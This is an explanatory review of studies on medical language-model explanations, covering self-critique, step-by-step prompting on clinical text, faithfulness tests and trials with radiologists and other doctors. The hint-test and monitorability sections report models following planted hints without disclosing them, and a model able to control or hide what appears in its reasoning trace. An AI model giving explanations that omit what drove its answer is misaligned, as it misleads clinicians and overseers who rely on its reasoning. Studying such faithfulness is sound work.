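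There is better evidence that training a model on explanations improves its answers. Sin and colleagues gave ten open models about 3,500 mathematics problems with the correct answers and had them write justifications. They then trained each model to predict its own justification from the question and answer, but not to predict the answer itself. Accuracy after training was higher than with plain prompting in 91.11% of the combinations they tested. Compared with asking for a justification without training, the training helped in 73.33% of combinations, and on MMLU-Pro it changed scores by less than a point either way. Training on the justifications improved the models' later answers by changing their parameters, but writing them did not improve the answers being justified, which had been supplied.

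Medical developers also train on written reasoning, though usually on reasoning that precedes the answer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model from the Korean company NAVER. The model's training data included 50,000 simulated questions from clinicians, each with a reasoning trace and a response from another model. On HealthBench Hard, which scores open-ended health conversations against rubrics, the finished model scored 51.48, compared with 23.80 for the model it started from. Because training included several other stages, these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the traces.

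### Does self-critique correct answers or spoil them?

The remaining way to reuse an explanation is to hand it back to the model for review. A review can repair a wrong answer or ruin a right one, much as AI advice can do to a reader. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate these two tendencies and find that prompts which improve one can worsen the other. The accuracy after a review is

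a × k + (1 − a) × r

where a is the accuracy before the review, k is the share of right answers that the model keeps and r is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The review helps only if r is greater than (1 − k) × a / (1 − a).

This condition is hard to meet when the model is already accurate. At 88% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one, so a review that makes 2% of the right answers wrong has to correct about 15% of the wrong ones to break even. At 95% accuracy, it has to correct 38%.

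*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model first reasoned step by step and answered. It then received the question, its answer and its reasoning, with an instruction to act as a critical reviewer, and either approved or replaced the answer. The loop could run up to ten times.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
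|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

Over all 2,017 questions, the reviews gained GPT-4o about two right answers and GPT-4o-mini about five. More rounds did not reliably help.

GPT-4o approved its first answer without changes in over 85% of cases on every test. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least about half of those. This is not very surprising, because the review added no new information. GPT-4o had the same knowledge as when it wrote the answer, and the text it was reviewing argued for that answer. A system that looked up a prescribing guideline before reviewing its answer might do better, but Zhan and colleagues did not test one.

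They did not test any reasoning models either. These models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and their traces can already contain checks, as R1's calculus trace did. A separate review would probably add less for them, and the break-even point is also harder to reach because they tend to be more accurate. This prediction rests on arithmetic and still needs to be tested by experiment.

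### Step-by-step prompts on clinical notes and exams

In the largest test of step-by-step prompts on clinical text, the prompts mostly hurt performance. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying notes, extracting facts and answering questions. They compared a prompt that asked only for the answer with one that asked for step-by-step analysis first.

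The step-by-step prompt lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3. These averages combine accuracy with measures of extraction and word overlap, so they are not percentages of correct answers. Weaker models lost more. Four other pairs of prompts, tried on four models, gave similar losses, so the specific wording probably did not cause the drop.

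Longer reasoning came with larger losses, even compared with direct answers to the same items. Wu and colleagues also had another model, OpenAI's o3, check the reasoning on three difficult tasks, and a clinical expert reviewed a sample of its judgments. o3 found unsupported or medically false statements in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A recurring mistake was treating a condition from the patient's history as current. When a model only has to copy a diagnosis out of a note, several sentences of analysis can help little, and each one could introduce an error.

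Step-by-step reasoning can also lower accuracy on exam questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy was 47.6% with direct answers and 41.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct ones wrong. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but after further reasoning it chose neostigmine, which would have made the poisoning worse.

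However, part of that 5.7-point drop may come from the experiment's output limit rather than from the reasoning. The experiment cut off every output at 256 tokens and counted an answer as wrong if a program could not find an answer letter in it. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it names an option.

Sources placed before the answer can also help or hurt accuracy. In the dermatology assistant described earlier, retrieval helped the weakest model most. Sadanandan and Behzadan found both effects with MedGemma on PubMedQA. The model scored 34.5% with only the question and 45.8% with the full abstract. With one half of the abstract it scored 44.5%, and with the other half 13.8%, far below its score with no source. The paper is inconsistent about which half was which. A doctor who saw a citation to that abstract could not tell that the model had received only the unhelpful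 half.

### Do these results apply to current reasoning models?

The appendix to the study by Wu and colleagues points to a narrower conclusion than the title, which suggests that reasoning itself fails on clinical text. They ran several Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning switched on and off. The table compares three conditions, and some of the scores in the first column are calculated from the reported differences.

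| Model | Reasoning off, answer only | Reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning on, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

Built-in reasoning raised every model's score, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of four of the five models and raised the other by 0.7 points. Adding the prompt with built-in reasoning on lowered all five scores, and Qwen3-32B fell from 41.0 to 34.5. The harm therefore seems to come from prompted reasoning rather than reasoning learned in training. This is good evidence against applying the headline result to current models, most of which reason by default.

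Other tests of built-in reasoning in medicine mostly show smaller benefits. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) turned on reasoning for Qwen models answering medical exam questions and found only small gains in accuracy. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) tested two models on questions about medical images. Reasoning generally helped, but the advantage was noticeable only on more complex tasks, and the output became less consistent.

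Results for a newer model are similar. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, scored 22.95 on HealthBench Hard with reasoning off and 23.80 with it on. On HealthBench Professional, which covers requests from clinicians, it scored 37.92 with reasoning off and 41.97 with it on. KMed-31B gained about nine points or more from reasoning on both tests, but its developers trained the two modes separately, so its gains aren't due only to turning reasoning on.

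Asking for extra steps seems to achieve little for models that already reason. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* describes a test in which models searching for complications around surgery had to fill in a reasoning field before giving their conclusion. General models improved significantly, contrary to the pattern in the study of 95 models, while reasoning models made only marginal gains that could have been chance. Older results on prompting are thus a poor guide to current models, since neither the benefits nor the losses carry over reliably.

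Whether reasoning helps depends on the task as well as the model. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Built-in reasoning did not improve the share of exactly correct codes and often lowered it, although partly correct codes became slightly more common. The test covered only a tenth of the data because reasoning made each answer more than 100 times slower. A coding department that turned on reasoning to get better explanations could get slower answers and fewer exactly correct codes.

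## Do explanations report what actually produced the answer?

If a model writes that it diagnosed meningitis because of the stiff neck, the stiff neck should have affected its answer. Researchers check such statements by changing the question, asking again and comparing the result with the explanation. One common test removes a finding the explanation cites, to see whether the answer changes. Another adds a hint, such as "the correct answer is B", to see whether the explanation mentions it. A third puts the correct option in the same position in every example the model sees, to see whether the model starts to favour that position and invents a medical reason for its answer.

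*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran all three tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using the same 100 MedQA licensing questions throughout.

### Removing a cited finding

In the removal test, each model answered in at most five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step was based on. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. They adapted this method from Madsen and colleagues, who found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

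| Model | Right at first | Right after a removal | Removals that changed the answer | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also point out that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and conclude that removing reasons helped more often than it harmed. That doesn't follow, because the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to lose and only 8 wrong ones to correct. It lost about 4.6 and gained about 2.5, which is why its accuracy fell. (For Claude, the paper gives a drop of one point in the text and eight in a table. The rates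 fit eight.)

The low rate of changed answers is also hard to interpret. In the published example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but kept the next sentence, which describes the boy's several hospital stays with bacterial infections. Even a model that relied heavily on the infections could still have given the same answer.

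Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, five of them open, with 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

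The average was 0.233, so more than three quarters of the cited concepts made no difference when removed alone. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 0.33 for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek R1.

More surprisingly, the score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). It was also lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently over ten runs (correlation −0.466). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts learned in training and then add plausible medical reasons. If so, a hospital that selected a model for accuracy and consistency might get less faithful explanations.

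### The newborn case

Bolla and colleagues illustrate their score with the case of a newborn girl who has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the most likely further finding. It chose low parathyroid hormone. Its explanation was that the baby probably had DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome deletion that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

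| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to a sign of bowel blockage | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are not findings in the case as printed. The first is the model's diagnosis and the second is its answer, so the researchers could not have removed either from the patient's description. If they sent the same question again, the answer changed by chance. If they deleted the option about parathyroid hormone, the answer changed because the model could no longer choose it.

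The verdict on the mother's substance use is also doubtful. Lithium in pregnancy is a classic exam clue for a malformed tricuspid valve, which was one of the wrong options. A model could mention the lithium because it had considered and rejected that option. Removing the lithium would then leave the answer unchanged even if the explanation were faithful.

### Why an unchanged answer is weak evidence

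Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer, as with duplicate guideline passages. If a model can recognise Chediak-Higashi syndrome from either the silver hair or the vacuoles alone, both clues score zero in a removal test, even if the model used both and its explanation is accurate. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

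Removing a finding can also leave the answer unchanged because the model favored that answer by a wide margin. The table shows two imaginary cases in which a model chooses between two diagnoses. In each case, the finding multiplies the odds of the chosen diagnosis by about 2.7.

| | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen diagnosis | 95% | 62% |
| Probability after removing the finding | 88% | 38% |
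| Does the answer change? | No | Yes |

The finding carries the same weight in both cases, but the score counts it only in the case with the narrow margin. Models tend to favor correct answers by wider margins than incorrect ones, and they repeat wide-margin answers consistently. Correct and consistent answers would therefore score lower even if every explanation were equally faithful.

This could account for the whole difference between 0.212 and 0.398. It would also explain why MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions but 0.382 on hard ones. But the shortcut theory predicts the same pattern, because memorised associations should work best on easy, familiar questions. These results therefore can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

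Chance pushes the score in the opposite direction. Over ten runs of an unchanged question, the six models gave their most common answer about 88% of the time on average. If the removal test used the same amount of randomness, at least 12% of repeat questions would have produced a different answer with nothing removed, which is about half of the 23.3%. Rewording a question can also change the answer. In the newborn case, one of three paraphrases led GPT-4o-mini to name a different chromosome deletion. Neither research team repeated the unchanged question as a control for its removals.

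Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited (the number of concepts on both models' lists divided by the number of distinct concepts on either). They warn that two models agreeing on an answer may not corroborate each other. The warning is reasonable, but the 8.8% is poor evidence for it, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3–14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. Its full explanations were much more alike, with average similarity scores between 0.66 and 0.89, where 1 means identical texts. The concept comparison may have counted "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" as different concepts.

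### Designs that could tell these readings apart

If removing one cited finding doesn't change the model's answer, other clues may overlap with that finding, the model may have favored the answer by a wide margin, or it may never have used the finding. Other measurements would distinguish these cases.

| Measurement | Clues overlap | Margin is wide | Findings unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after removing one cited finding | Same | Same | Same |
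| Odds of the answer after removing one | Almost the same | Clearly lower | Same |
| Answer after removing all cited findings | Probably different | Probably different | Same |

Researchers would also need to remove an equal number of findings that the explanation did not cite, since deleting half a case could change the answer for many reasons. If the explanation is faithful, removing the findings it cites should affect the answer more than removing the others. To test the shortcut theory, researchers could compare correct and incorrect answers that the model gave with similar confidence.

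Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, came closer to this by measuring changes in the probabilities of the answers. They took 30 MedQA questions, had another model remove one concept at a time, and collected 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept was

effect = Σ p′(y) ln [ p′(y) / p(y) ]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) is its probability after the removal. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For the two imaginary cases above, it is 0.04 in the clear case and 0.12 in the close one, so the margin still influences it. However, Matton and colleagues compared concepts within the same question, where the starting margin is the same for all of them.

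They then calculated the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it. A value of 1 would mean that citations followed influence exactly. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all with wide intervals. These explanations were partly faithful. This result is more informative than a low share of changed answers, although the models are now old.

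Even with such a correlation, explanations can omit the concept that most affected the answers, as in one of their cases. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food and fluids, and the question asks for the best long-term treatment. The description of her mental status on arrival as alert and oriented affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

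Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They described real records from seven datasets to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the datasets covered heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Five other models then predicted each model's answer on a similar record that differed in one or two features, both with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

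gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself as well as general knowledge about the disease.

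This test handles overlapping clues better. If an explanation shows that several findings point the same way, observers can predict that the answer will stay the same when one of them changes, and the explanation gets credit. The test also covers combinations of changes, which Mayne and colleagues say most earlier tests miss. But its tasks were yes-or-no predictions from short descriptions, which are far simpler than a clinical note. In the models Mayne and colleagues list, 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. For the largest models, the rate was mostly between 6% and 8%.

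Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input don't suit written self-explanations. Results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that such tests can work if the altered inputs are realistic and the score doesn't depend on the answer changing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) views the removal test more favourably. It calls the work of Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing solution for clinical reasoning and recommends extending it from multiple-choice answers to written lists of possible diagnoses. Such lists could also reveal smaller effects, such as a diagnosis dropping from first place to second.

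### Planting a hint

For the hint test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. Accuracy rose to 99–100% when the hint was right and fell sharply when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
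| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal test. Here the answers changed, so the hint mattered, and neither overlapping clues nor wide margins can explain why two of the models never mentioned it. The exact rates are less certain because the researchers requested only two to four sentences of reasoning and used a program to search them for phrases such as "the hint suggests". The program would have missed a sentence like "the question gives B as correct". Manual checks of a sample found no errors, but the researchers still treat their rates as lower bounds.

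A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in a question gives the model a hint. If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the doctor may mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion.

Hint tests of this kind date back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts and showed that models' step-by-step explanations could leave them out. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. Anthropic later wrote that its newer models hardly used such hints, so the test no longer worked.

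Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the 2025 experiment on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, using general-knowledge and science questions. All of the models still followed some hints, although they followed wrong hints less often than right ones. They were more likely to acknowledge relying on a hint when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because models sometimes find the right answer on their own on a second attempt. After Redwood removed the questions where this happened, the difference fell to 19 points.

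Models disclose harmful hints more often than helpful ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. For these and other recent models, Redwood could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left the hint out. The results also depended on which model judged the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus rated DeepSeek R1's reasoning as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same transcripts. Percentages from different hint studies are therefore hard to compare.

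### Is leaving out a hint always unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. In their hint tests on three small open models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint when it had changed the answer. They then replaced the unfaithful-looking traces with three dots, a test that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the traces in those cases had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint.

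They also sampled more traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma-3-4B would mention it in at least one of 16 traces rose to nearly 90%. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach about the same figure, and a doctor normally reads only one explanation. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra traces made little difference.

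Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of a trace false, but an omission matters to a doctor if it concerns the factor that decided the answer. The dots test can show that the model needed the trace. Even then, the words may not describe the computation the model carried out while writing them.

### Moving the correct option

The position test gave the clearest negative result. Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was B, followed by a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. Gemini's accuracy rose from 87% to 97%, whereas a preference for B would have lowered it.

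No explanation mentioned the position of the options, but position hardly affected the answers, so the models had almost no biased choices to justify with invented medical reasons. The omission therefore isn't evidence for or against faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues found stronger effects in 2023. Newer models may be more robust, and the three examples may also have been too few to establish a pattern. Redwood marked the suggested option with a black square in ten examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the mark to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where it could.

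### What developers report about current models

No single test covers every way a reasoning trace can mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that hint tests look for justifications of an answer the model had already chosen. Deleting or corrupting parts of the trace can show whether the model needed the text. A model could also hide information in its exact wording, so researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance falls.

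Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, still record some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that in some scenarios the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's. Astra is also considerably better at controlling what appears in its trace. A model probably could not deliberately hide its reasoning without this ability, but having it does not make Astra's traces unfaithful.

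These reports cover general safety, and the developers test faithfulness in different ways. A hospital can't learn from the reports how often a current model's explanation of a diagnosis omits the finding that led to that diagnosis.

### What a doctor can still learn from an unfaithful explanation

An unfaithful explanation can still contain correct medical information. In the warfarin example, the model might have chosen option A only because it tends to choose A, but its statement that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin is true, and a doctor can confirm it in a drug reference regardless of how the model arrived at it. The same applies to a colleague's advice, since human experts also describe their own reasoning only approximately.

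Afolabi and colleagues provide some evidence that unfaithful explanations and false medical claims are separate problems. Five physicians rated the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. They flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings, even though the same models had followed planted hints, mostly without mentioning them. However, the answers' average scores for medical accuracy were between 3.5 and 4.0 out of 5.

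Checking the stated facts can't reveal an influence that the explanation omits, such as the doctor's own suggestion, and it gives little indication of how the model will handle the next patient. A model that always chooses option A may describe the warfarin interaction correctly today and choose A again tomorrow for a patient who is allergic to the antibiotic listed as A. For a single prescription, a doctor mainly needs the stated facts to be true and to apply to the patient. A hospital deciding whether to use the model for thousands of patients has more reason to care about faithfulness.

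## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

Clinicians often do better with AI than without it, but that doesn't show that explanations help them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found positive results in 76 of 87 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. Designs that explained the AI's output or showed its uncertainty had both good and bad effects. Isolating the effect of an explanation requires comparing the same answer with and without it, and few trials do this.

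### What access trials leave out

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who received suggestions from GPT-5 with doctors who had no AI. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses for each written case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. Doctors in the GPT-5 group answered each case before and after seeing its suggestion. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected their answer in 85 of these. Because the trial had only these two groups, it can't show whether a fuller explanation would have persuaded more doctors.

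The 20-point gap between the groups in that trial is a safer estimate than the larger before-and-after gain in the GPT-5 group. That group's first answers were right in only 25.4% of cases, 12 points below the group without AI, perhaps because doctors who knew that help was coming tried less hard.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Any part of the display could have produced the gain. For example, a reminder to ask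 about a recent flight may help a doctor who is missing a blood clot more than any written reason for a diagnosis.

In an older experiment, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants using a standard clinical rule correctly identified only 10% of the patients who had strep throat. With AI advice, they identified 60–62%. The figure was nearly the same whether the advice came with the model's general performance record, a breakdown of which symptoms had contributed to the prediction, or examples of other patients. The AI clearly helped, but the explanations added no detectable benefit over the performance record. Comparing explained advice only with the clinical rule could therefore wrongly credit the explanations with the improvement.

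### The radiology experiment

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of language model explanations on doctors. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed in each diagnosis instead of picking it from a list. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz and ranged from brain metastases to rare infections.

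The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others saw text that GPT-4 had written in response to three different prompts. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the text.

| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | Average length of the text | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
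| A bare diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| A list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that beat having no AI by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The comparison with the bare diagnosis is the most relevant here because both groups received a single diagnosis and differed mainly in how much explanation came with it.

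In the example that Spitzer and colleagues publish, even the "bare" output includes some explanation, so the comparison isn't quite between an explanation and none. A 59-year-old woman who has been blind in one eye for years develops pain in it. Scans show a mass behind the eye and others in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The cause is a melanoma of the eye that has spread. The "bare" output suggests cancer that probably began in the eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", and gives reasons in three sentences. The step-by-step output gives the same diagnosis more firmly and goes through the findings under six headings. One is "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contains no laboratory result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. The list puts metastatic carcinoma first and doesn't mention melanoma.

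The step-by-step text in this example also gives the diagnosis first and then justifies it, so it is a post-hoc explanation even though it is called "chain of thought". The prompt asked GPT-4 to diagnose the patient "and explain step-by-step", in that order.

The experiment used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. The article dates the experiment to late 2025, but this is probably a mistake, because Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same effects in a preprint that March.

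### Where the seven points came from

GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference could easily be chance variation between runs of the same prompts. But every radiologist in a group saw the same text, so one answer that was correct by chance would have helped all 23 members of the reasoning group.

The published results show where most of the advantage comes from. Spitzer and colleagues report how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, split by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The table combines their percentages after converting them to counts using the group sizes.

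| | Bare diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4 was right | 15 | 16 |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Right diagnoses from these cases, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| Cases where GPT-4 was wrong | 5 | 4 |
| Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | 28.3% | 30.4% |

The reasoning group's entire 7.2-point advantage (73.9% versus 66.7%) comes from cases where GPT-4 was right. The reasoning group had one more such case and followed the correct advice slightly more often. Correct diagnoses made despite wrong advice contributed about equally to both groups' totals. The reasoning group had four cases with wrong advice and the other group had five, so the reasoning group's success rate on those cases may have been a little higher, but the two sets of cases were not the same.

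Spitzer and colleagues knew that GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats and tried to correct for it. In one analysis they kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The advantage of reasoning was no longer significant, and accuracy was highest with the list. The researchers object, fairly, that this selection removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The percentages also fit a set of just eight cases, which is too few to rule out a real benefit of the 4.4 points observed between reasoning and the bare diagnosis.

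In another analysis they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reasoning itself helped. The adjustment is somewhat awkward, however, because a text of 189 words has more room for mistakes than one of 63. By the same reconstruction of the counts, half of the step-by-step explanations for right diagnoses contained an error, compared with two of 15 in the bare-diagnosis group. If the radiologists mostly ignored such errors, adjusting for them makes the reasoning group look better than it was.

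Radiologists seem to have ignored flaws in GPT-4's explanations. When its diagnosis was right, those in the reasoning group agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was sound and 94.0% if it was flawed. The advantage of reasoning over the bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 percentage points after further adjustment for decision time, the length of the advice and the length of the radiologists' answers. That figure probably understates the effect, since length is part of what distinguishes an explanation from a bare answer.

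Step-by-step explanations may have made these radiologists a few points more accurate, but the headline difference of 7.2 points seems too large because it includes GPT-4's own better score.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. This holds when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63.3% of cases if its justification was sound and 80.0% if it was flawed. The reasoning group repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases.

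Radiologists shown the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those given a bare diagnosis with hardly any reasoning. They repeated wrong diagnoses in 25.0% of cases when the accompanying reasons were sound and 30.6% when they were flawed. A press release from LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that both short answers and lists can foster misplaced confidence, but the figures support only the warning about lists.

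The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others, and cite research from the 1970s on how people overlook causes that a diagram leaves out. That could explain the cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not those where it was second, when the radiologists may have trusted the ranking.

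All these rates need some caution because a matching diagnosis doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the advice. A radiologist may make the same mistake as GPT-4 independently, since the same scan can mislead both. The radiologists also didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't calculate how often they adopted correct advice or resisted wrong advice.

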